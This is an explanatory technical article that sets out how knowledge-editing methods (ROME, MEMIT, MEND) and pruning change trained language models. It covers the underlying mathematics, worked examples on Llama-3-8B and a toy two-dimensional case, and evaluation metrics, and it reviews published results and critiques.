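# Model editing and pruning as ways to change a language model: goals, costs and failures

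## What is model editing, and what is pruning?

Model editing and pruning are two ways to change a language model after training. Model editing, which many papers call knowledge editing, changes a model's answers about chosen facts, such as who holds an office, while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Pruning removes parts of a model so that it runs faster or needs less memory, ideally without changing its behaviour at all. Both methods act on the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and both take far less computation than training a new model. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) classes both as "interventions" on a trained model and remarks that researchers have mostly developed such interventions in isolation from one another.

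### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that researchers in both fields use heavily, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them according to the model's technical description, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector is a running total of the embedding and the layers' outputs so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

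A layer makes two additions. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream on arrival at layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block.)

The attention block, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between tokens. It consists of attention heads, 32 per layer in Llama-3-8B. Each head multiplies the vector at the current position by a query matrix, and the vectors at this and all earlier positions by a key matrix. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The head uses these shares to average a further set of vectors, the values, and an output matrix maps the average back to 4,096 entries. The heads run in parallel and the block adds up their outputs,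 so deleting a head removes one term from the sum.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) handles each position separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the version in the Llama family as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big).$$

The gate and up projections each expand the 4,096 numbers to 14,336. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones to nearly zero, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each of the 14,336 resulting values is a neuron. The down projection then shrinks the list back to 4,096 numbers. The output of the block is $\sum_i a_i w_i$, where $a_i$ is the value of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is column $i$ of the down projection.

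That sum can be read as a memory. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues describe a neuron's input weights as a key that detects some pattern in the input, and its column of output weights as the value that the block adds when the pattern occurs. Barez, Wu and colleagues write more cautiously in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that attention mainly routes information between positions, while MLPs "often" transform features and retrieve facts. Editing can change what the columns add to the sum, and pruning can delete some of its terms.

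After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Two constrained problems

Suppose a model names the wrong president of Mexico. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses this case to explain its scoring: someone puts in the question "Who is the president of Mexico?", and the edited model should output "Claudia Sheinbaum". A target answer exists, and so does an enormous set of other answers that should stay put. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, express this as a problem over the weights $\theta$, starting from the original weights $\theta_0$:

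$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}(\theta),\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}(\theta_0)\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

The edit loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}$ is small when the model gives the new answer a high probability. The capability loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}$ measures performance on a reference set of other text, $d$ is a distance, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated damage. An earlier survey, *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), used the same framing and described the field's methods as special cases of one constrained problem.

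Pruning has no target answer. It has a budget. Barker, Paraskeva and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models*, attach to the weights $W$ a mask $M$ of ones and zeros, where a zero removes a weight, and look for

$$\min_M\ \mathcal{L}(W\odot M;\mathcal{D})\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(M)\le\rho.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on a data set $\mathcal{D}$, $D(M)$ is the density, or share of weights kept, and $\rho$ is the largest density allowed. Sparsity is one minus density. There are too many masks to try them all, so practical methods rank weights or components by an importance score that is quick to compute, often using a small text sample called calibration data.

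The two formulas have almost the same elements, but preserving behaviour is a constraint in editing and the objective in pruning. An edit can therefore fail because the model keeps giving the old answer. Pruning can always reach its size target, but it is uncertain how much behaviour the model will lose with the deleted weights. An edited model normally has as many weights as before and runs no faster. A pruning mask can only keep or delete existing weights, though some pruning methods also adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

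Both formulas have the same weakness. Everything else the model does is too much to measure, so they use a finite sample of it and don't measure damage outside that sample.

### The arithmetic on Llama-3-8B

The difference in scale is easiest to see on a real model. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) prints the shape of every matrix in Llama-3-8B, which is enough to count the weights in one layer:

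| Part of one layer | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output projections | 2 × (4,096 × 4,096) | 33,554,432 |
| Key and value projections | 2 × (4,096 × 1,024) | 8,388,608 |
| Gate, up and down projections | 3 × (4,096 × 14,336) | 176,160,768 |
| Normalisation scales | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Whole layer | | 218,112,000 |

The MLP holds about 81% of the layer. Its down projection alone has 4,096 × 14,336 = 58,720,256 entries.

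An editor who wants to change this matrix can restrict the change to rank one, which means adding the product of a column vector $u$ and a row vector $v^\top$:

$$W'_{\text{down}} = W_{\text{down}} + u\,v^\top.$$

The vector $u$ has 4,096 numbers and $v$ has 14,336, so 18,432 numbers describe the whole edit, about one for every 3,186 entries in the matrix. At 16 bits per number, they take up 37 kilobytes. The edit still changes all 59 million entries unless the vectors contain zeros, because the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ changes by $u_i v_j$.

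Such an edit is selective because it changes the output by different amounts for different prompts. For a vector $a$ of neuron values, the new matrix gives $W_{\text{down}}\,a + u\,(v^\top a)$, so the edit adds the direction $u$ in proportion to the match between $v$ and $a$. The block's output stays exactly the same when a prompt produces neuron values at right angles to $v$, and shifts strongly along $u$ when the values are close to $v$. Real prompts fall in between, and much of the work in editing goes into choosing $u$ and $v$ well. ROME, an early and much-studied method, computes them from the fact's subject and its new answer.

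Now the pruning side. Dropping 8 of the 32 layers deletes 8 × 218,112,000 = 1,744,896,000 weights, or about 3.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The full model has

$$32\times 218{,}112{,}000 + 2\times(128{,}256\times 4{,}096) + 4{,}096 = 8{,}030{,}261{,}248$$

weights, where the middle term covers the embedding table and the output matrix for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and the last term is one final normalisation. The cut therefore removes 21.7% of the model. It removes a quarter of the layers, however, and under the convention that Barker and colleagues follow, density counts only the matrices that pruning can touch, so the same cut has a sparsity of 25%. Papers differ on this, and a reader comparing their percentages has to check which total they divide by.

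The residual stream allows a transformer to run with a quarter of its layers missing. Removing layer $\ell$ sets $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$, so the next layer receives a vector of the right length but without the two terms that layer $\ell$ normally adds. The removal also affects every later layer, because each now computes its own contribution from an altered input.

### Structured and unstructured pruning

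Dropping layers is one form of structured pruning, which deletes whole components. *Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) divides structured pruning into depth pruning and width pruning. Depth pruning removes entire layers, or the attention block or MLP within a layer. Width pruning removes rows and columns of weight matrices, which makes the remaining layers narrower. For example, removing one neuron from a Llama-3-8B MLP deletes a row of the gate projection, the matching row of the up projection and the matching column of the down projection, 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights in all. Pruning can also remove attention heads, though this is more complicated in newer models. Llama-3-8B has only 8 key-value heads for its 32 query heads, so removing one key-value head also removes the four query heads that depend on it, a total of 5.2 million weights.

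Unstructured pruning sets the individual weights that seem least useful to zero, without changing the shape of the matrices. Because any pattern of zeros is allowed, the best unstructured mask at a given density always scores at least as well on the pruning objective as the best structured one. But the zeros don't automatically reduce computation time, because graphics processors and standard software libraries multiply dense matrices very efficiently and gain little from scattered zeros.

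Removing scattered weights can increase the memory a matrix needs. Barker and colleagues computed the storage for one attention matrix of OPT-2.7B, an older Meta model, with half its weights removed. When the removed weights were scattered, the matrix took about 1.50 times its original memory, because each remaining 16-bit weight needs a 32-bit index to record its position, which triples its storage. Removing half the heads or channels reduced the memory to 0.50 times the original, since a smaller dense matrix needs no index. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity, which keeps two weights in every group of four, reduced it to 0.5625 times. On the small edge device where they timed the model, their most fine-grained sparse routines ran slower than the dense ones even with most of the weights removed.

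Structured pruning speeds up a model, though how much depends on the hardware. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), LLaMA-7B ran 1.36 times as fast at 20% sparsity and 2.20 times as fast at 50% on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The gains were smaller on a B200, a data-centre chip with far more memory.

### What each field measures

Researchers score an edit on efficacy, generalization and specificity. Efficacy is the model's accuracy on the edited prompt, and generalization is its accuracy on rewordings of that prompt. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used ten unseen rewordings per edit. Specificity, or locality, covers questions unrelated to the edit. Some papers call efficacy "reliability" and generalization "generality". *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) defines accuracy as the share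 of the answer's tokens that the model ranks first, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. This measure can overstate an edit's success if the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens, because the model then never has to produce the answer unaided.

Specificity has two versions that are easy to confuse. One compares the edited model's answers to unrelated questions with the correct answers, and the other compares them with the original model's answers, right or wrong. An edit that happens to correct an unrelated wrong answer raises the first score and lowers the second.

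Pruning researchers score the whole model, and their quickest measure is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

where $P(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, has a perplexity of about 6.4 on WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia text, in the tests by Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues. Roughly speaking, the model is as unsure of each next token as if it were choosing among 6.4 equally likely ones.

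The other common measure is benchmark accuracy retained, the pruned model's score divided by the original's. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier method, LLM-Pruner, retained 94.97% after removing 20% of the weights and briefly retraining. The ratio can mislead on multiple-choice tests. With four options, guessing earns 25% on average, so a model that falls from 65% to 25% has retained 38% of its score even though it now does no better than guessing. The remaining measures are speed and memory, which are hard to interpret unless the device is named.

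A good result on one field's measures is weak evidence of a good result on the other's. An edit that does nothing leaves perplexity and benchmark scores unchanged and gets perfect specificity against the original model, so only efficacy and generalization show that it failed. Conversely, testing an edited model on a few unrelated questions can miss general damage. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) describes a single ROME edit that raised Llama2-7b's perplexity to about 9,613, and therefore proposes using perplexity to detect such damage in edited models.

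A small drop in a compressed model's average score can also hide the collapse of a particular capability, as Wang and Bagci (2026) describe in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a test of compressed models on financial tasks, WikiText perplexity ranked the compression methods correctly for classification but wrongly for questions with numerical answers. Pruning with Wanda preserved much of the classification performance, while numerical question answering largely collapsed. The test's format also matters. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used questions that the unpruned model could answer both with and without a list of options. After heavy pruning, the model could often still pick the right option when it could no longer produce the answer itself.

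Pruning research could borrow specificity from model editing. Measured against the original model over all prompts, not only those near an edit, it is very nearly what a pruner wants to preserve. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) does something close to this for models made of many specialised sub-networks. It counts how often each compressed model gives exactly the original's answer and how many test items the compressed model newly fails or newly passes. Many answers flipped even when the net score changed little, because the gains and losses cancelled.

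## How do ROME, MEMIT and MEND change a fact?

ROME, MEMIT and MEND all install a new fact by adding an update to the weights of MLP blocks. ROME computes the two vectors of the rank-one edit $W' = W + uv^\top$ with a formula, MEMIT extends the formula to thousands of facts at once, and MEND trains a small auxiliary network to produce the vectors. The original papers appeared in 2021 and 2022, and the only model tested in all three was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. Their scores are now outdated, but newer editors such as AlphaEdit and UltraEdit still build on their update rules.

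### Tracing a fact through the model

ROME begins with a search for the place where the model recalls the fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for instance (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). Their search method, causal tracing, runs one prompt through the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" passes through normally. The researchers record the residual stream at every token and layer, along with the probability of "Seattle".
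2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. This destroys much of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restoration run, they add noise again but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

The indirect effect of the restored vector is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third. Repeating the third run for each token and layer shows where restoring a clean vector raises this probability most.

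Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one. Late layers at the last token of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from that position. The new finding was a second peak in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring one vector there, at layer 15, raised the answer's probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

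The researchers next separated the MLPs from the attention blocks. Restoring the output of a single block did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. They also froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state and repeated the restorations. Restoring a clean vector in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring one higher up still worked, so the MLPs in between must be making necessary changes to the subject's vector.

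From this, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" hypothesizes that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact, so editing just one would be enough. For GPT-2 XL, it chooses layer 18. Some facts don't follow the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", not the last word of the name.

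### The down projection as a store of keys and values

The neuron-by-neuron reading of an MLP treats every column of the down projection as a separate value. ROME uses a coarser picture, in which the whole matrix $W$ is one store. A key $k$ is the entire list of neuron values that arrives at $W$ when the model processes the last token of a subject, and the stored value is the output $Wk$. (These keys have nothing to do with the keys in attention.) If the columns of $K$ are all the keys from training and the columns of $V$ are their values, the assumption is that training has made $W$ the least-squares solution of $WK \approx V$. Inserting a fact then means solving

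$$\min_{W'}\ \|W'K-V\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad W'k_*=v_*,$$

where $k_*$ stands for the subject and $v_*$ carries the new property.

Finding $k_*$ takes only some forward passes. The editor puts the subject's name after various short random prefixes and averages the neuron values at the name's last token. The paper's main text gives the number of prefixes as 50 and its appendix as 20, but the exact number seems to matter little. Leaving prefixes out lowered ROME's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1.

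ROME finds $v_*$, which has no formula, by gradient descent on a vector $z$, with all the weights held fixed. It substitutes $z$ for the MLP's output at the last subject token and adjusts $z$, in at most 20 steps, until the model gives the new object a high probability. A second term in the loss penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model places the Space Needle in a new city but still describes it as a tower.

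With both vectors in hand, the update is

$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},\qquad C=KK^\top.$$

Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives $W'C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. The old matrix was already optimal for the old pairs, so $WC = VK^\top$, and subtracting leaves $(W'-W)\,C=\Lambda k_*^\top$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the update, and the requirement $W'k_*=v_*$ determines $\Lambda$. Nobody has a list of the old keys or values, but the formula doesn't use the values $V$ and needs only the second moments of the keys. Meng and colleagues estimated those from 100,000 vectors of neuron values on Wikipedia text.

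### A two-dimensional example

The matrix $C$ is the least intuitive part of the formula, and two dimensions are enough to show its effect. Let $k_*=(1,0)$, with old output $Wk_*=(2,0)$ and new value $v_*=(0,3)$. The edit has to change the output by $v_*-Wk_*=(-2,3)$. Any other key $k$ receives a share $s(k)$ of that same change:

$$W'k-Wk=s(k)\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad s(k)=\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

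If $C$ is the identity matrix, $s(k)$ is the first coordinate of $k$. The key $(0.6,\,0.8)$ receives 0.6 of the change, so its output moves by $(-1.2,\,1.8)$.

Now let

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $C^{-1}k_*=(1,-1)$ and the denominator is 1, so $s(k)$ is the first coordinate minus the second. For the key $(0.6,\,0.8)$, $s(k)=-0.2$, which gives a much smaller shift of $(0.4,\,-0.6)$ in the opposite direction.

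This $C$ is what a store with exactly two keys, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, would produce, and those keys explain the result:

| Key | Share if $C$ is the identity | Share with the second $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, the fact under edit | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,1)$, the other stored key | 1 | 0 |
| $(0.6,\,0.8)$ | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0 | −1 |

With the identity as $C$, the edit completely overwrites the value of the other stored key, $(1,1)$. With the correct $C$, that value does not change, and the output for $(0.6,\,0.8)$ changes little because that key lies close to $(1,1)$. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the output for $(0,1)$ did not change with the identity but now moves by the full amount in the wrong direction. This adds nothing to the error that the formula minimises, since no stored key points that way.

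So $C$ protects the outputs for kinds of text that were common in the sample. This protection is statistical, and it is weakest for unusual keys and keys that resemble $k_*$. For example, editing the Eiffel Tower's location is more likely to change the model's answers about other Paris landmarks than its answers about chemistry. To measure these side effects, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for editing methods to install. Each comes with rewordings and with prompts about neighbouring subjects whose answers should not change.

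### The flaw in ROME's code

Researchers who used ROME soon found that a single edit could occasionally wreck a model. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently traced the problem to the published code, which did not quite match the published formula. The formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout. The code used $k_*$ in some places and $k_o$, the key of the plain prompt without any prefix, in others:

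$$\Delta_{\text{code}}=\frac{(v_*-Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_o}.$$

In the correct version, the denominator $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$ is always positive, but with two different keys it can be almost zero. In the example above, a plain key of $(1,\,0.99)$ would make the denominator 0.01 instead of 1, and the update would be about a hundred times too large. The plain prompt would still produce exactly $v_*$, because the small denominator cancels, but only in the direction of $k_o$. Such an edit can install its fact at the chosen layer while ruining the output for nearly everything else.

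Yang and colleagues found that the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that broke GPT-2 XL and 9.60 for ordinary edits, while the numerators differed only by a factor of two. The worst edit raised the model's perplexity from 69 to 26,085. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the destructive edits concerned one-word subjects at the start of the prompt. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, and its neuron values look very different from those of later tokens. A random prefix moves the subject out of first position, so only the averaged key looks normal. Llama models mostly avoid this collapse because their tokenizers put a special start marker before the text, but they collapse too when the marker is removed. Llama-2-7B also broke on 21 CounterFact statements whose subjects end in a full stop, which Yang and colleagues did not explain.

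The repair, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. When Gupta and colleagues applied 5,000 edits to GPT-J, each to a fresh copy, r-ROME raised the overall score only from 89.3 to 92.2, because destructive edits are rare. The difference was much larger when the 5,000 edits accumulated in one model, where efficacy was 62.4% with the original code and 97.9% with r-ROME. The sudden collapses disappeared, though a slow decline over long runs remained. Later comparisons have adopted r-ROME, including the one in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how the field scores edits.

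Preventing collapse does not necessarily make the edit succeed. When Yang and colleagues used the averaged key throughout in GPT-2 XL, efficacy was only 5% on the subjects that had previously caused collapse. This is because the new value is stored under the averaged key, while a plain prompt that begins with the subject produces a different key. Placing random text before the test prompt raised efficacy to 100%, but generalization only to 17%. A milder form of the mismatch affects other subjects too. According to *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024), even rewordings of the same subject can have quite different keys, which makes the model's own neuron values unreliable as keys for an edit.

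### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME inserts one fact, and its designers meant it as a tool for studying storage. In Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, much the same team turned it into a method for thousands of facts. MEMIT drops the exact constraint and treats the new pairs as additional data for the least-squares fit:

$$W_1=\arg\min_{W'}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|W'k_i-m_i\|^2+\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\|W'k_i-m_i\|^2\Big).$$

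The first sum runs over the $n$ old pairs of keys and values, the second over the $u$ new ones. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the new values as the columns of $M_1$, the solution adds

$$\Delta=R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},\qquad R=M_1-W_0K_1.$$

Here $W_0$ is the old matrix, so $R$ is the difference between what it outputs for each new key and what it should output. $C_0$ again represents the old keys. MEMIT estimates it as $\lambda$ times the average of $kk^\top$ over sample text, where $\lambda$ is typically 15,000.

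For a single fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s=k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$. In the two-dimensional example, $s$ is 1, so MEMIT would make half of the change, moving the output from $(2,0)$ to $(1,\,1.5)$ instead of $(0,3)$. A larger $\lambda$ makes $s$ smaller, which weakens the edits and protects the old outputs more. ROME has no such setting because any scaling of $C$ cancels in its formula.

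MEMIT also divides the work among layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to a range of MLPs, layers 3 to 8, and the procedure edits all six:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector $z$ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the residual stream at layer 8, at the last subject token. The gap between $z$ and the current vector is the total change to make.
2. At layer 3, MEMIT computes the keys, sets the target values so that the layer contributes one sixth of the gap, and applies the update for all facts together.
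3. It runs the facts through the altered model again, since the edit at layer 3 has changed the input to every later layer. Layer 4 then takes one fifth of the remaining gap, layer 5 one quarter, and so on until layer 8 takes whatever is left.

If every layer hit its target, each would contribute one sixth of the change. In practice the least-squares fit falls somewhat short, and later layers make up part of the difference because MEMIT remeasures the remaining gap at each layer. The change can be divided this way because the residual stream adds up the layers' outputs. Meng and colleagues spread the change across layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust.

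### MEND: a trained network that writes the edit

MEND came first of the three, and it needs neither causal tracing nor a matrix $C$. It starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, observed that this gradient has a very simple form. Take a matrix $W$ with input $x$ and output $y=Wx$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. The entry $W_{ij}$ influences the loss only through $y_i$, and it does so in proportion to $x_j$. Its derivative is therefore $\delta_i x_j$, and the whole gradient is

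$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=\delta\,x^\top,$$

a matrix of rank one. Strictly, this holds for one example at one token position. A prompt with several tokens gives a sum of such matrices, and MEND handles each of them separately.

The two-dimensional example shows why the raw gradient is not good enough. With the loss $\tfrac12\|y-v_*\|^2$ and input $(1,0)$, $\delta$ is $(2,-3)$, and one gradient step of size 1 adds the same matrix that ROME would add if $C$ were the identity. Plain fine-tuning therefore also changes the output for the stored key $(1,1)$. An editor could avoid this by replacing the row vector $(1,0)$ with $(1,-1)$, as ROME does when it multiplies by $C^{-1}$. MEND trains a network to make this kind of replacement.

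The network takes $x$ and $\delta$ as input and returns altered versions $\tilde x$ and $\tilde\delta$. The edited matrix is

$$\tilde W=W-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde x^\top,$$

with a trained step size $\alpha$ for each layer. Working on the two vectors is what makes the method affordable. Even a purely linear map from the full gradient of a $d\times d$ matrix to a rank-one edit would need $2d^3$ weights, or two trillion for $d = 10{,}000$. MEND's network has a single hidden layer with low-rank weights, and matrices of the same shape share one network apart from a few layer-specific numbers. Before training, it passes its input through unchanged, so it begins as ordinary fine-tuning and improves from there. That starting point matters. In a small GPT-2 model, a random start cut edit success from 86% to 27%, and leaving out the normalisation of the inputs cut it to 2%.

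Training consists of rehearsing edits. Each step draws an edit (a question and its new answer), a reworded version of the question, and an unrelated input. MEND applies the edit and computes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=0.1\,\big(-\log p_{\text{edited}}(y'\mid x')\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\big).$$

The first term is small if the edited model gives the correct answer $y'$ to the rewording $x'$, and the second is small if its predictions for the unrelated input $x_{\text{loc}}$ barely change. The gradient of this loss updates only the editor network, and the language model returns to its original weights before the next practice edit. MEND therefore trains directly for generalization and specificity, while ROME depends on its assumptions about storage for both. Training took less than a day on one GPU even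 for models with more than 10 billion weights, and each edit then takes about a tenth of a second.

What MEND's editor protects depends on the unrelated inputs in its training set, which Mitchell and colleagues drew at random. This can leave closely related facts unprotected. In one of their examples, they corrected a small model's answer to "Who is the president of Mexico?" to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and the edited model then named him as the vice president too.

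A second weakness is that the editor network is fitted to the weights it trained on. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that its edits get worse as the model's weights move away from those, until they stop working. Later systems have kept parts of the design. *PropMEND* (2025) relaxes the training losses so that an edit can carry over to questions that depend on the new fact. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that UltraEdit and RLEdit still take normalised pairs of activations and gradients as input.

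Memory-based editors leave the original weights unchanged. *Aging with GRACE* (2022) keeps a list of keys, each with a radius and a replacement value. When a layer's activation falls within a key's radius, the editor substitutes that key's value. *WISE* (2024) writes its edits into a copy of one MLP layer, and a router sends each prompt through either the copy or the original.

### The reported results

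The ROME and MEMIT papers, both by Meng's group, compared the editors on CounterFact with GPT-J. The ROME paper tested single edits over 2,000 statements, and the MEMIT paper tested runs of 10,000 edits. An edit counts as a success if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. This test is lenient because the model may still produce a third answer.

| Editor, GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
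|---|---|---|---|
| *Single edits* | | | |
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| *10,000 edits* | | | |
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

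For single edits, ROME was the only method in the table that did well on all three measures. After fine-tuning, the model also gave the new answer for most neighbouring subjects. Generated text showed a similar pattern. After ROME had told GPT-2 XL that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but still gave Robert Millikan's field as physics. Models edited with ROME also made mistakes that the scores don't capture. After an edit crediting the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's text more consistent with the inserted facts, but somewhat less fluent, than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning.

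At 10,000 edits, MEND's scores are nearly identical to the unedited model's, so its specificity is high only because the edits had almost no effect. Fine-tuning kept its efficacy, but the model's text became so repetitive that Meng and colleagues called it a complete generation failure. MEMIT still performed well on every measure. Its lead over ROME is probably exaggerated, because the comparison was made before ROME's code was fixed. When Gupta and colleagues tested the repaired version, r-ROME, it still reached 97.9% efficacy and 96.2% generalization after 5,000 consecutive edits, though specificity had fallen to 59.5%. For up to about ten edits, ROME generalized better than MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues attributed to ROME's exact constraint.

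MEND looks much better in its own paper, with 88% edit success on GPT-J and hardly any rise in perplexity. But Mitchell and colleagues measured damage on unrelated text, while CounterFact measures it with prompts about close neighbours of the edited subject. Retraining MEND on CounterFact raised its generalization in GPT-2 XL to 97.0% but lowered its specificity to 5.5%.

### Does it matter where the fact is?

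ROME and MEMIT first locate a fact and then edit at that location, on the assumption that an edit works best where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They ran causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, and used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine different layers. Many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

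ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves very little variation for causal tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with scores for rewordings and for neighbouring subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with a second data set. They also tried tasks that ought to suit tracing better, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing did best on an artificial task in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noised subject, as in causal tracing itself. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

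Their explanation is that information about the subject builds up in the residual stream over many layers, and a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers usually harms it badly, so it ought to matter where information enters.

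The finding undermines Meng and colleagues' argument in the ROME paper that the success of their edits confirms that middle-layer MLPs store facts. If edits succeed almost as well at layers where a fact does not seem to be stored, success is weak evidence of where the fact is stored. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also reports that many individual traces lack the pattern seen in the averages. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), rewording a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changed the layer that tracing identified from 16 to 12 or 20.

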